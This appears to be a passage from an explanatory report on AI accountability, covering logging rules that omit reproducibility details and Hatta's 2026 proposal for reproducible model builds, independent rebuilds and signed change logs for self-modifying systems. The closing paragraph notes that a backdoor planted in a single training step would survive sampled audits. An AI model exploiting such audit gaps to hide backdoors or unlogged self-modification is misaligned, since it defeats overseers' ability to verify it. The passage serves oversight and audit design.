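The logging rules cover events but don't mention the details needed to repeat a computation, such as random seeds, kernel versions and batch sizes. A company could therefore comply fully and still be unable to reproduce any of its system's answers. Its logs would help establish what the system did and when, as OpenAI's transcripts did, but not which weights or training data were responsible.

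In June 2026, Hatta proposed much stricter rules, modelled on reproducible builds of ordinary software. Licences such as the GNU General Public License require anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code, which protects users because they can compile it into a working program. Users have no such assurance that a neural network's training code will produce a working model, so Hatta wants developers to make the whole process of building a model reproducible.

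Under this proposal, developers would publish a machine-readable list of every input, including the exact training data, and make training deterministic. If deterministic training isn't feasible for a large model, they would state in advance how much numerical difference they allow and which statistical test they will use to compare results. They would also name the hardware or supply software that makes other hardware behave the same way. Since few users could afford to retrain a model, independent organizations would retrain it, or at least rerun it, and publish hashes of the results.

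Hatta adds two requirements for future systems that modify themselves. They would need to keep a signed, append-only log of every change they make to their code, data or weights, and their modified versions would have to remain reproducible. Hatta calls reproducibility a research target because no existing design has been shown to achieve it. The requirements for today's systems would apply first in government purchasing, defence and safety-critical medicine.

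Hatta recognizes that cost limits the proposal. At 2026 prices, few organizations could afford to reproduce a model with a trillion parameters, and strict rules might favour the large companies that can. Hatta would therefore begin with small specialized models and let auditors rebuild only samples of a training run. Sampling would make audits of large models affordable, but a backdoor planted in a single step would be almost as hard to find as before.
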